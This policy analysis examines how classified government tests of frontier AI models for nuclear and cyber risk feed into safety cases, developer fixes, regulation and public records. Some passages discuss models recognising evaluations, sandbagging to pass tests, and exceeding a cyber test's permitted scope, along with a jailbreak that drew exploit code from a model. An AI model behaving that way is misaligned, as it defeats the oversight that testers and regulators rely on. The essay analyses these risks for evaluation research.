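OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 is a good example of open evidence for the second sub-claim. The company used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering relevant to proliferation. The other, on which o1 scored 70%, had 87 questions that called for expert knowledge and extra calculation. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help develop a nuclear weapon, but added that its assessment was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive one would require the Energy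 Department. Some developers test less. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under one heading, but its four automated benchmarks are all about biology or chemistry.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes an argument that would support the third sub-claim without any test. She says in the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, a classifier to guard them is moot. She is right that a model can't reproduce a document that wasn't in its training data. But open literature may include secrets that only a cleared reader would recognise, so a developer would struggle to show that its training data contains none. The model might also work out a correct answer from public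 physics.

### What secrecy adds to a test

For nuclear risk, the most important gain is that weapons designers can grade a model's answers against correct ones. Without those correct answers, an uncleared physicist might raise the alarm over a confident but wrong answer, or dismiss an answer because of one odd-looking choice that is actually correct.

Cleared evaluators may also know what real adversaries have tried, including methods that a developer has never heard of and so can't test for. Goemans and colleagues build their safety case from "risk models", each combining an attacker, a method and a target. One of their defeaters is that governments may keep attack methods secret for national security reasons.

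Intelligence about past attempts would also help evaluators estimate what people can do without the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says red-team reports rarely include this baseline. An agency that knew where earlier weapons programmes got stuck could check whether the model gets past those points.

Access to real protected systems matters most for cyber tests, as when Mythos found weaknesses in classified government computers. It also matters for the nuclear claim, because a thief would have to get past a site's guards, alarms and networks, whose details are often sensitive or classified. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening the sites' security may be more appropriate than focusing on the models. That seems right for this part of the argument, since better security also protects against thieves who don't use AI.

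Keeping questions out of training data is the weakest reason to classify a test. Secret questions are much less likely to leak, but preventing leaks doesn't require a security clearance. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a small public set of questions as a cheap substitute for long tests of AI agents, suggests refreshing the questions, keeping them private until the test, or drawing a new sample each time.

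### How open tests compare with restricted ones

No known published study compares the same model's results on an open test and a classified one. The agencies could easily make this comparison, since they can run the open test themselves, and it would be the most direct evidence of what secrecy adds.

The closest published evidence suggests that open tests measure only part of what makes a model dangerous. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on a public multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. The model's developer cautions that the test measures knowledge relevant to chemical threats, not the ability to develop or use a chemical weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) uses the same test on an earlier model and combines it with studies of how much that model helps people.

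*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such tests can support a safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months assessing the argument. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the tested abilities in real use.

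*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of expert red-teaming and human trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. For example, three weapons designers with two days might reach a different conclusion from ten with a month.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Without a published comparison of open and classified tests, this example uses only hypothetical figures to illustrate the value of a classified test. A model counts as dangerous here if it gives significant help towards a nuclear weapon, and the chance of this before any test is assumed to be 5%. An open test catches 60% of dangerous models and clears 80% of safe ones, while a classified test catches 90% and clears 95%. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 would be dangerous and 9,500 safe.

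| | Open test | Classified test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 200 | 50 |
| Safe models that pass | 7,600 | 9,025 |
| Dangerous models that fail | 300 | 450 |
| Safe models that fail | 1,900 | 475 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a failure | 14% | 49% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answers and separates the quality of the test from the starting estimate. To get the odds after a result, multiply the odds before it by the likelihood ratio:

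*P*(result if the model is dangerous) ÷ *P*(result if the model is safe).

The starting odds are 1 to 19. A pass on the open test halves them (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5), and a pass on the classified test cuts them by nearly 90% (0.1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.105). A failure multiplies the odds by 3 on the open test and by 18 on the classified test.

The classified test makes the most difference when a model fails. A model that fails the open test is still about six times as likely to be safe as dangerous, so a developer under commercial pressure could persuade itself that the failure was a false alarm. A model that fails the classified test is about as likely to be dangerous as safe, and releasing it without further tests would be reckless. A pass on the classified test adds only about two percentage points to the probability that the model is safe, but that is a large gain when the possible harm is a nuclear explosion.

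The developer will usually have run the open test first. If the model passed it and the two tests' errors are independent, a classified pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 2.6% to 0.3%, and a classified failure raises it to 32%. The classified test would add less if both teams used the same poor prompts and so missed the same abilities.

A reviewer who is told only that the model passed can't make any of these updates, because even a useless test produces passes. If a test cleared 95% of both safe and dangerous models, a pass would leave the chance of danger at 5%. The reviewer needs both error rates. If she knew that a test caught 90% of dangerous models and assumed that it failed only 5% of safe ones, she might read a failure as a 49% chance of danger. If the test actually failed half of the safe models, the chance would be 9%.

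*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about red-teaming. If a method draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to draw harmful output from a particular model is no evidence that the model is safe. Kaur also points out that relabelling or summarising a result can't add evidence that the test didn't produce. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security firm, but this part applies a standard theorem.

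Public statements about federal testing contain far less information than the reviewer needs. In September 2026, CBS News reported that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for government review and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the process "productive". Outsiders can't infer anything about Astra's safety from that.

The agencies may not know their tests' error rates, because nobody has a set of models known to be dangerous to try a test on. Barrett and colleagues decided against giving numerical estimates in their main findings, partly because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. A weapons laboratory could get better estimates by making dangerous models on purpose. It could fine-tune copies of a model on Restricted Data in a guarded facility, see how many the test caught, and then destroy them. But if the test caught nine of ten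 such models, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 56%. At that rate, a model that passed would still have a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, which is hardly better than with the open test.

### How a secret test can mislead

A test can have a correct answer key and still be invalid. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) describes "proxy substitution", in which a benchmark measures success at its own tasks instead of the ability those tasks are supposed to represent. A classified multiple-choice exam on weapons physics could have this problem too. It would have a better answer key than an open exam, but it still wouldn't show whether a beginner could use the model's answers.

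A test can also be too short to catch rare behaviour. Kaur calculates that 520 harmless answers barely help to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. Improving the questioning helps more than adding questions. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a method succeeds with 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single unsuccessful run of that method is as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 harmless answers on an ordinary benchmark.

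That is a good argument for giving weapons designers and skilled AI engineers plenty of time with the model. For the most demanding tests, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see little further gain, which could easily take longer than a 30-day window.

Further training can undo a good result. Suppose a model passes the classified test, leaving a 0.6% chance that it is dangerous, and the developer then trains it for another two months, with a 2% chance of making it dangerous. The overall chance is then about 2.5%, almost what it would have been after the open test alone. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to ask how long a safety case stays valid, because developers are working to improve many of the abilities that would undermine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that other industries maintain a safety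 case from the start of development until the system is retired.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, reports that the model can often tell an evaluation from real use even when it doesn't say so. The post's author thinks this isn't distorting the results much yet, but expects later models to get better at recognising tests. A classified test might be especially easy to recognise, since few ordinary users ask detailed weapons questions on a network with no internet access.

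A model could pass both the open and the classified tests by deliberately underperforming, in which case the second pass would add almost nothing to the first. Goemans and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as a partial check, because it would be hard for a model to hide an ability that testers were training it to use. They also warn that a hostile state might have better training examples than the testers do. A weapons laboratory is better placed both to run this check and to match such a state's examples, because it can fine-tune the model on answers it knows to be correct.

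Outsiders can't repeat a classified test or catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this complaint about the NSA's cyber test. For nuclear tests, a second weapons laboratory could write its own questions and test the same model. If both laboratories had the error rates in the example and made their mistakes independently, two passes would reduce the chance to about 0.06%. The real figure would be higher because the laboratories' staff share much of their training and data.

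### Secret evidence in a published argument

Researchers have started to work out how a safety case can use evidence that its readers aren't allowed to see. Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer disclose that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) goes further, arguing that a small trusted group should examine sensitive evidence before a claim gets the standing of peer-reviewed science. It cites classified peer review as a precedent. If nobody can examine the evidence this way, the paper recommends that the developer narrow the claim. It acknowledges that the group's members might have conflicts of interest or leak what they see.

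*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving private auditors secure access to companies' confidential information. That would work well for trade secrets, but the auditors would need security clearances to read a classified nuclear evaluation.

A developer that cites a classified test may be relying on evidence that none of its own staff has read. This differs from a developer redacting its own safety argument, as Anthropic did with its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. The report argues that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Anthropic blacked out some passages in the public version, but it wrote the full report and knows what they contain.

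For the nuclear claim, the developer could follow the advice of Barrett and colleagues and state that the third sub-claim rests on a classified test, with the test's date and the model version. It should also say how strong the argument would be without that test. In the hypothetical example, readers would see a 2.6% chance of danger on the open evidence and 0.3% with the classified result added, so they would know how much the argument relies on a result they can't check.

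A developer that can't get error rates from the agency could still make a narrower claim, as OpenAI did for o1 when it based its conclusion on the unclassified information it had. That claim is weaker, but an outside physicist with access to the model and the questions could check it.

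## What developers are told

When a classified test finds a weakness in a model, the developer's engineers have to fix it, but most of them are not allowed to read the finding. They want to know which answers were dangerous, why, and whether a proposed fix works. The agency also wants the weakness fixed, so it has to decide how much it can safely tell them.

Suppose weapons designers find that a model reliably corrects a mistake that most beginners make. NNSA could tell the developer in at least five ways, listed from least to most revealing.

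| Channel | What the company might receive |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "The model raises concern." |
| Risk rating by topic | "Weapon design: high. Radiological devices: low." |
| List of indicators | Signs that a user is working on a weapon, cleared for release to the company |
| Labelled synthetic prompts | Invented conversations, each marked harmful or harmless |
| Full briefing | The question, the answer and the mistake, explained in a secure room to employees with clearances |

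### Verdicts and ratings

A developer that receives only a verdict can delay the release or make the model refuse nearly every nuclear question. It has few options in between, because its engineers don't know which topic caused the concern. If the fault lay in one of eight topics, they could find it in three retests by blocking four topics first and halving the possibilities each time. That would take three months if each test took a month, and the agency might refuse the retests because a series of verdicts can reveal what the test covers.

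A favourable verdict is also hard to use. The engineers don't know whether the model passed easily or nearly failed, so they can't judge how much more training would change the result.

A rating by topic lets engineers change how the model answers questions about weapon design and leave its answers about nuclear medicine alone. They still don't know which answers led to the rating, or how bad an answer has to be to count as "high". If they guess wrong, they may block many harmless answers about physics and miss the ones that worried the testers.

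Anthropic seems to receive something between a verdict and a set of ratings. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that NNSA "shares only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive nuclear information. The company also wrote that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself, so it has no results to compare with a metric that is hard to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer consider all the evidence when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. For nuclear risk, the main evidence is a summary of tests whose details NNSA keeps from the company.

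Ratings would be more useful if everyone knew what they meant. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The company is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. An agency could use such a scale to rate a classified finding without describing the attack. An engineer who learned that a jailbreak was easy to find but worked for only one task would know to look for a quick, narrow fix.

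However, the first criterion would be awkward for nuclear weapons, because a high score would come close to confirming that the model's answer was correct, and that fact may itself be secret. The agency might therefore have to withhold the score that the developer most needs.

### Indicators and synthetic prompts

NNSA and Anthropic used the two middle channels to build their nuclear classifier because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations. Anthropic says working around these limits was the hardest part of the project.

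Engineers can turn a list of indicators into instructions for a classifier without knowing why each indicator matters, but the list is hard to extend without those reasons. For example, a list of signs that someone is planning a burglary might include asking when the neighbours go on holiday. An engineer would know to add questions about their alarm and their dog, because everyone understands burglary. With nuclear weapons, the reason behind an indicator may be secret, so engineers can't safely add to the list or tell when it is out of date.

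Synthetic prompts let engineers see how the indicators apply to particular conversations. If the classifier marked a synthetic conversation harmless and NNSA considered it harmful, the engineers would learn that their instructions were too narrow to cover it, even if NNSA couldn't explain its judgment.

People tend to invent clear cases when they write synthetic conversations. Anthropic found that its real traffic was "more complex and surprising" than its synthetic data and that real conversations often fell into grey areas. It most needs NNSA's opinion on those conversations, but it can't send them. It could write a new conversation that raises the same difficulty, without the user's words or personal details, and ask NNSA to label that. NNSA would have to watch for pairs of prompts that differ in a single technical detail, since different labels would reveal that the detail matters.

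Engineers don't learn from either channel whether the model's answers are correct. They can build a program that detects users who seem to be working on a weapon, but they don't know which of the model's abilities would help those users.

### Briefing cleared employees

In a full briefing, employees with the right clearance and a need to know can see the questions, answers and grades. They can ask why an answer worried the testers and discuss possible fixes. The testers may still withhold some information, for example if a question came from an intelligence source that the employees have no need to know about.

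Some OpenAI employees have security clearances. Some of its researchers were to advise on the weapons laboratories' use of its models, and the company said of its Pentagon agreement that "cleared OpenAI personnel are in the loop", according to mitú's *The United States government is mad that Anthropic won’t let them*. Both statements are about the government's use of OpenAI's models and don't establish that these employees receive classified findings about the models OpenAI sells to the public.

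No developer appears to have published rules on what a briefed employee may tell her colleagues, but the general rules on secrecy imply strict limits. She can't repeat the finding, put it in an email or confirm a colleague's correct guess. She can't write it into the company's software either. An instruction to the classifier that described the beginners' mistake would put classified information on computers that aren't approved to hold it, and so would training examples that taught the model to avoid the correct answer.

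Her fix therefore has to work without containing the secret, which may mean blocking a much wider topic. Students and reactor engineers would get more refusals. Her colleagues would see the complaints, and she couldn't explain why the block was worth the trouble. A manager who wanted to release the model on time might discount a warning that came without reasons. If she were the only person briefed and she misunderstood the finding, nobody else at the company could notice.

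A developer's cleared employee could ask the agency to approve wording that she can share with her colleagues. The result would be similar to NNSA's list of indicators, but she would know how the classifier works and could ask for the information that would improve it most. This is probably the best use of cleared employees, since a weapons designer may not know which facts an AI engineer can use.

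Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators during pre-release testing. For a classified test, those staff would need clearances, or they would have to wait outside and answer questions about the software.

### Small developers and open-weight models

Only a government agency can clear a company's employees or approve its secure room, and the agency first has to decide that the work justifies it. Companies that already have defence contracts can get this approval much more easily. A start-up with twenty employees might have nobody cleared to attend a briefing. Companies that sell AI to the government are therefore likely to learn more about the dangers of their own public models than companies that don't.

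Publishers of open-weight models have a different problem, which clearances alone wouldn't solve. Anthropic can run a classifier because conversations with Claude pass through systems it controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run the model without a classifier, so a list of suspicious behaviour by users is of little help to the developer. The developer could give the list to the companies that host its model, but a list shared with hundreds of companies probably wouldn't stay private for long.

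A developer that can't withdraw a model after release would have to make the model itself safer before publishing it, perhaps by removing dangerous material from its training data. The Frontier Model Forum considers such filtering promising but says its effectiveness is still an open question. To filter well, the developer would need to know which facts would help someone build a weapon. That information is much closer to the secret than a list of warning signs, and it is what an agency is least willing to share.

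### How findings spread between companies

Companies can use the Frontier Model Forum to pass on some of what they learn. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which did not test Grok 4 for nuclear risk, isn't among them.

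The agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities, including help with nuclear weapons. Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to design tests or improve safeguards. This limit makes it less risky for a company to tell a rival about a problem. But the agreement can't give a company the right to pass on government secrets, and NNSA could presumably restrict even an unclassified list to the company that received it.

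The Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures under the agreement. They had also produced guidance and test data for cyber and biological risks. The Forum didn't mention any equivalent for nuclear risks. It planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the group.

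The Forum also has a group working on nuclear and radiological risks, which includes members' staff and outside specialists in nuclear security and disarmament. It aims to build a common understanding of the threats and how to test for and reduce them. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because of "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is the risk that true information will help someone do harm. An attention hazard is the risk of pointing attackers towards an idea they might have overlooked, even if all the facts are public.

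Secrecy also affected which questions the group studied. In 2025, the Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, where experts said progress was hard without highly classified information. The participants avoided the problem by studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear plants instead of weapon design. That was a sensible choice for an uncleared group, and theft is one of the more serious risks. But as a result, the group's main public paper is of little use to an engineer whose model has done worryingly well in a weapons designer's test.

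The Forum hopes to develop nuclear security tests that don't use sensitive or classified information. It has strong reasons to publish little about threats and test questions, but weaker reasons to withhold basic facts about its members' defences. For example, it could say how many of the six monitor for nuclear misuse, and whether any company besides Anthropic has received NNSA's indicators, without naming the companies or helping an attacker.

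### Changes made after government feedback

The NNSA classifier is the clearest public case of a safeguard that resulted from classified testing. The 2026 system cards add little. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that NNSA's results inform "targeted safety measures" but named no change to that model. The card also lists biology red-teaming and a cyber assessment by CAISI. Anthropic's later cards that year contain even less about nuclear testing.

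Developers have described their changes in more detail when they could see the attack. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts at first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Its engineers could hardly have done so if they had received only a "high" rating for the product's security.

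Even unclassified findings can take time to reach developers. On 3 August 2026, Britain's AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July. OpenAI has since called for clearer procedures for notifying developers of such incidents. A classified finding could take longer, because someone would first have to decide what the developer is allowed to know.

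The most detailed account from 2026 concerns Claude Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

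Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had good reason to present the outcome favourably, and with its two newest models offline, it was under heavy pressure to make a change.

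Anthropic could also question the finding because it had the report. It repeated the tests on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, which supported its claim that the technique had not unlocked any ability unique to Mythos. If the finding had been classified and Anthropic had received only a verdict, its uncleared engineers could not have repeated the tests or shown that older models could already do what worried the government.

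## What civilian regulators, legislators and the public are told

Officials who regulate AI developers often learn even less about a classified test than the developers do. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and the European Union let officials demand a good deal of evidence about a model, but don't give them a right to read classified findings. The US government decides who can read those.

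### Who may demand evidence

Federal law controls access to federal secrets, and a state can't override it. A company employee who gave a classified result to an uncleared state official would risk prosecution, even if a state law appeared to require the disclosure. Often the company has no report to hand over anyway. NNSA, for example, gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance.

| Body | Evidence it may demand | Could a developer hand over a classified result? |
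|---|---|---|
| California's emergency services office and attorney general | Safety frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports | No, and the state's law allows redactions |
| New York's financial regulator and attorney general | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2027 | No |
| The European Commission's AI Office | Documents, further information, access to the model | Only with the US government's permission |
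| US banking supervisors | Banks' records of how they choose and check a model | Only to cleared staff with a need to know |
| Private auditors | Whatever their contract with the developer allows | Only to cleared auditors with a need to know |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. With each new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

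A developer may black out passages to protect national security or comply with federal law. It must then describe, as far as it can, what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. That rule is of little use if a weapons laboratory never gave the developer the full text. The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a testing contract could limit what the state receives.

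A worrying test result may not count as an incident either. California's definition mostly covers harm that has already happened, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test. But the Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A company would therefore take a legal risk if it publicly called its model safe after a private warning from NNSA, though the attorney general would struggle to prove the case without access to that warning.

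New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Any state, including Illinois, would face the same federal limit, no matter how much its own law allowed officials or auditors to see.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand any further information it needs to check compliance, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. American secrecy doesn't exempt companies from those rules, so a company that can't share a classified result has to satisfy the Commission with other evidence. Although the Commission has no weapons designers, it could produce some of that evidence itself.

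Private auditors have no legal powers of their own. Companies can limit their access and disregard their evaluations, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

All these bodies can usually ask for the company's own tests. These give regulators a reasonable amount of evidence about cyber risk, since a company can share its own measurements of a model's hacking ability, but very little about nuclear risk, because Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own.

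### How agencies pass findings down

The quickest way to share classified findings is a tear line. An agency puts the sensitive details at the top of a report and a safer version at the bottom, below a line where a reader could once tear the page. For example, the agency might explain above the line how it learned of an attack, and below it only that the attack works and how to stop it. This is fast because the people who know what is secret write both parts together.

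A tear line works well when the conclusion is less sensitive than the method. Nuclear findings often don't meet that condition because the grade itself can be secret, which may leave nothing useful to put below the line.

An agency writes an unclassified summary as a separate document and can tailor it to a particular reader. For example, a summary for a banking supervisor could focus on payment systems and omit military networks. But the supervisor can't compare the summary with the classified original, so she has to trust that the agency hasn't softened it.

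An agency can also declassify a finding, after which anyone may read it. The agency that classified the finding can do this at any time, unless it is Restricted Data, in which case the Energy Department has to decide. A finding that is declassified automatically after ten years will come too late to help decide whether to release a model, but it could still help researchers work out whether the tests were any good.

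Another option is to give a few officials security clearances. Since 2010, the Department of Homeland Security has run a programme that clears state and local officials, normally to Secret. A cleared official in California could read an NSA finding if the agency agreed that she needed it. Like a developer's briefed employee, she couldn't share it with colleagues or cite it in a public penalty notice. She could ask the company for its own tests on the relevant subject, but her request couldn't reveal the finding.

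Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but their aides do. The agencies still have a good deal of control over who gets a briefing, and they usually brief the committees that oversee them. For the NSA, these include the intelligence committees. The law requires the executive branch to keep those committees informed of intelligence activities, though it is debatable whether testing a company's chatbot counts as one. A senator on the Commerce Committee, which received the Hawley and Blumenthal testing bill, may therefore hear less than a colleague on the Intelligence Committee.

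A briefing also leaves legislators with little they can repeat. When Senator Warner and an anonymous official gave different accounts of the Mythos test, outsiders had no document to check them against.

### One finding in three versions

Lark, the imaginary model that its developer plans to give to banks and utilities on 1 March, can illustrate what gets lost. Suppose the NSA tests it in February. The version for cleared readers might be:

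> We tested the 20 January version of Lark on a copy of a federal payment network. Lark took control of the network without human help in 6 of 20 attempts with its safeguards off, and in 1 of 20 with them on. The best earlier model never succeeded. Lark used an unpatched flaw in Harrow gateways. We know about the flaw from monitoring a foreign intelligence service.

The version for an uncleared regulator might be:

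> In February, government evaluators tested the 20 January version of Lark. Without safeguards, it took over a well-defended financial network in a substantial minority of attempts, which no earlier model had done. The developer's safeguards greatly reduced its success rate but did not eliminate the risk. This summary omits the network, the method and the exact figures.

And the public might read:

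> Government tests found that Lark could carry out serious attacks on financial networks. The developer is strengthening its safeguards. Organisations should install security updates promptly.

Cleared officials can act on the first version straight away. They can warn the network's operators, ask the developer to delay the release and get the manufacturer to repair the gateways. They can also see that the evidence for the safeguards is thin, because after one success in 20 attempts the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. They would want more attempts before relying on the safeguards.

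The regulator's version is enough to open an inquiry. A state official could ask for the developer's own cyber tests of the January version and compare them with its published risk summary. A banking supervisor could advise banks to wait before connecting Lark to their payment systems. Neither would have enough evidence to justify a fine or a ban if the developer replied that its safeguards had solved the problem. The phrase "greatly reduced" seems to support the developer, because the regulator can't see that the claim depends on 20 attempts.

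The agency could fix much of this by giving the regulator the two success rates. Unlike the source and the flaw, the rates probably don't need protection. They reveal nothing about the gateways or the foreign service, and an attacker who knew that Lark sometimes succeeds would gain little from knowing how often.

The public version supports only general precautions. A company's security team might install updates sooner, and a journalist would know what to ask. Nobody could use it to choose between Lark and a rival model, because it doesn't compare them. Publishing it could also encourage attackers to try Lark, so the agency would have a good reason to wait until the manufacturer had repaired the gateways, but much less reason to stay silent after that.

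### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI was well placed to write the second and third versions because it is a civilian body that works with cleared evaluators. In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to unnamed sources in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction.

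The account is probably right. In November, the Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The halt was supposed to last only while agencies implemented the order, but it evidently continued after the White House declared the framework finished. Despite the halt, CAISI and its British counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, which may be because the model came from a Chinese company.

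CAISI continued to test models internally, according to two sources cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article also notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list weaknesses that Britain's institute found but none that CAISI found. So outsiders couldn't use the companies' documentation to make up for CAISI's missing reports.

Even the testing agreements became harder to find. In May, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had removed its announcement of CAISI's new testing partners less than a week after posting it. The Wall Street Journal's sources attributed the removal to the White House.

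In late July, NIST introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Unless those areas include weapons or hacking, the scores won't replace the assessments that CAISI stopped publishing.

By November, CAISI had no permanent leader, and the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. Critics feared that the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but the critics' concern matters more for anyone who can't read the full reports, such as a regulator, because they have to rely on the independence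 of whoever summarises them.

There was no public sign by early December that CAISI had resumed its regular reports.

### What Congress has asked for

On 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to several cabinet secretaries and the White House chief of staff about restrictions on advanced AI models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm calls the letter bipartisan, though all five senators it names are Democrats.

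The senators asked what standards make a model a national security risk, which agencies decide, and under what legal powers. They also asked how a company could challenge a restriction, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability. The government could answer these questions without describing any tests. Warner already receives classified briefings as vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, so an unclassified answer would mainly help colleagues and voters who don't receive them. No such answer was publicly known by early December.

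Hickok had criticised the executive order in June for leaving Congress in this position. She pointed out that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. She added that it provides no way to obtain the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. She contrasted this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and keep records that courts or outside experts can eventually review.

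Her first criticism is the strongest. A yearly summary could give the number of models tested, the number designated and any changes that developers made, without revealing test tasks or model flaws. The other two are less clear-cut. The GAO can review most federal programmes at Congress's request, even if an order doesn't mention it, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. The order also leaves the Freedom of Information Act unchanged, so people can still request records. The comparison with cars is imperfect because published AI test results could help attackers in a way that crash-test results don't.

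The White House has offered few reasons for keeping the unclassified parts private. In August, an unnamed official said that their being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios, quoted in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The official asserted a right to withhold the framework without explaining why. The government gave fuller reasons in October, when the lawsuit begun by this complaint forced it to respond.

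### What freedom of information requests can reach

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The Act doesn't cover private companies, so nobody can use it to request a developer's own files. Four exemptions matter most for tests of AI models.

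| Exemption | What it protects | Example from a model test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | The NSA's tasks and threshold |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Restricted Data, or cyber threat information that companies share |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | A developer's model design or customer list |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and presidential communications | A draft of the testing rules |

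In August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked four agencies for the framework, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the programme. It also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. It limited the request to material that officials had described as unclassified, leaving out the classified benchmarks and thresholds. It sued on 1 September, and later that month the two sides agreed on a narrower request.

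On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. They were the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners. The government listed no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal, and the details come from a blog post, Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

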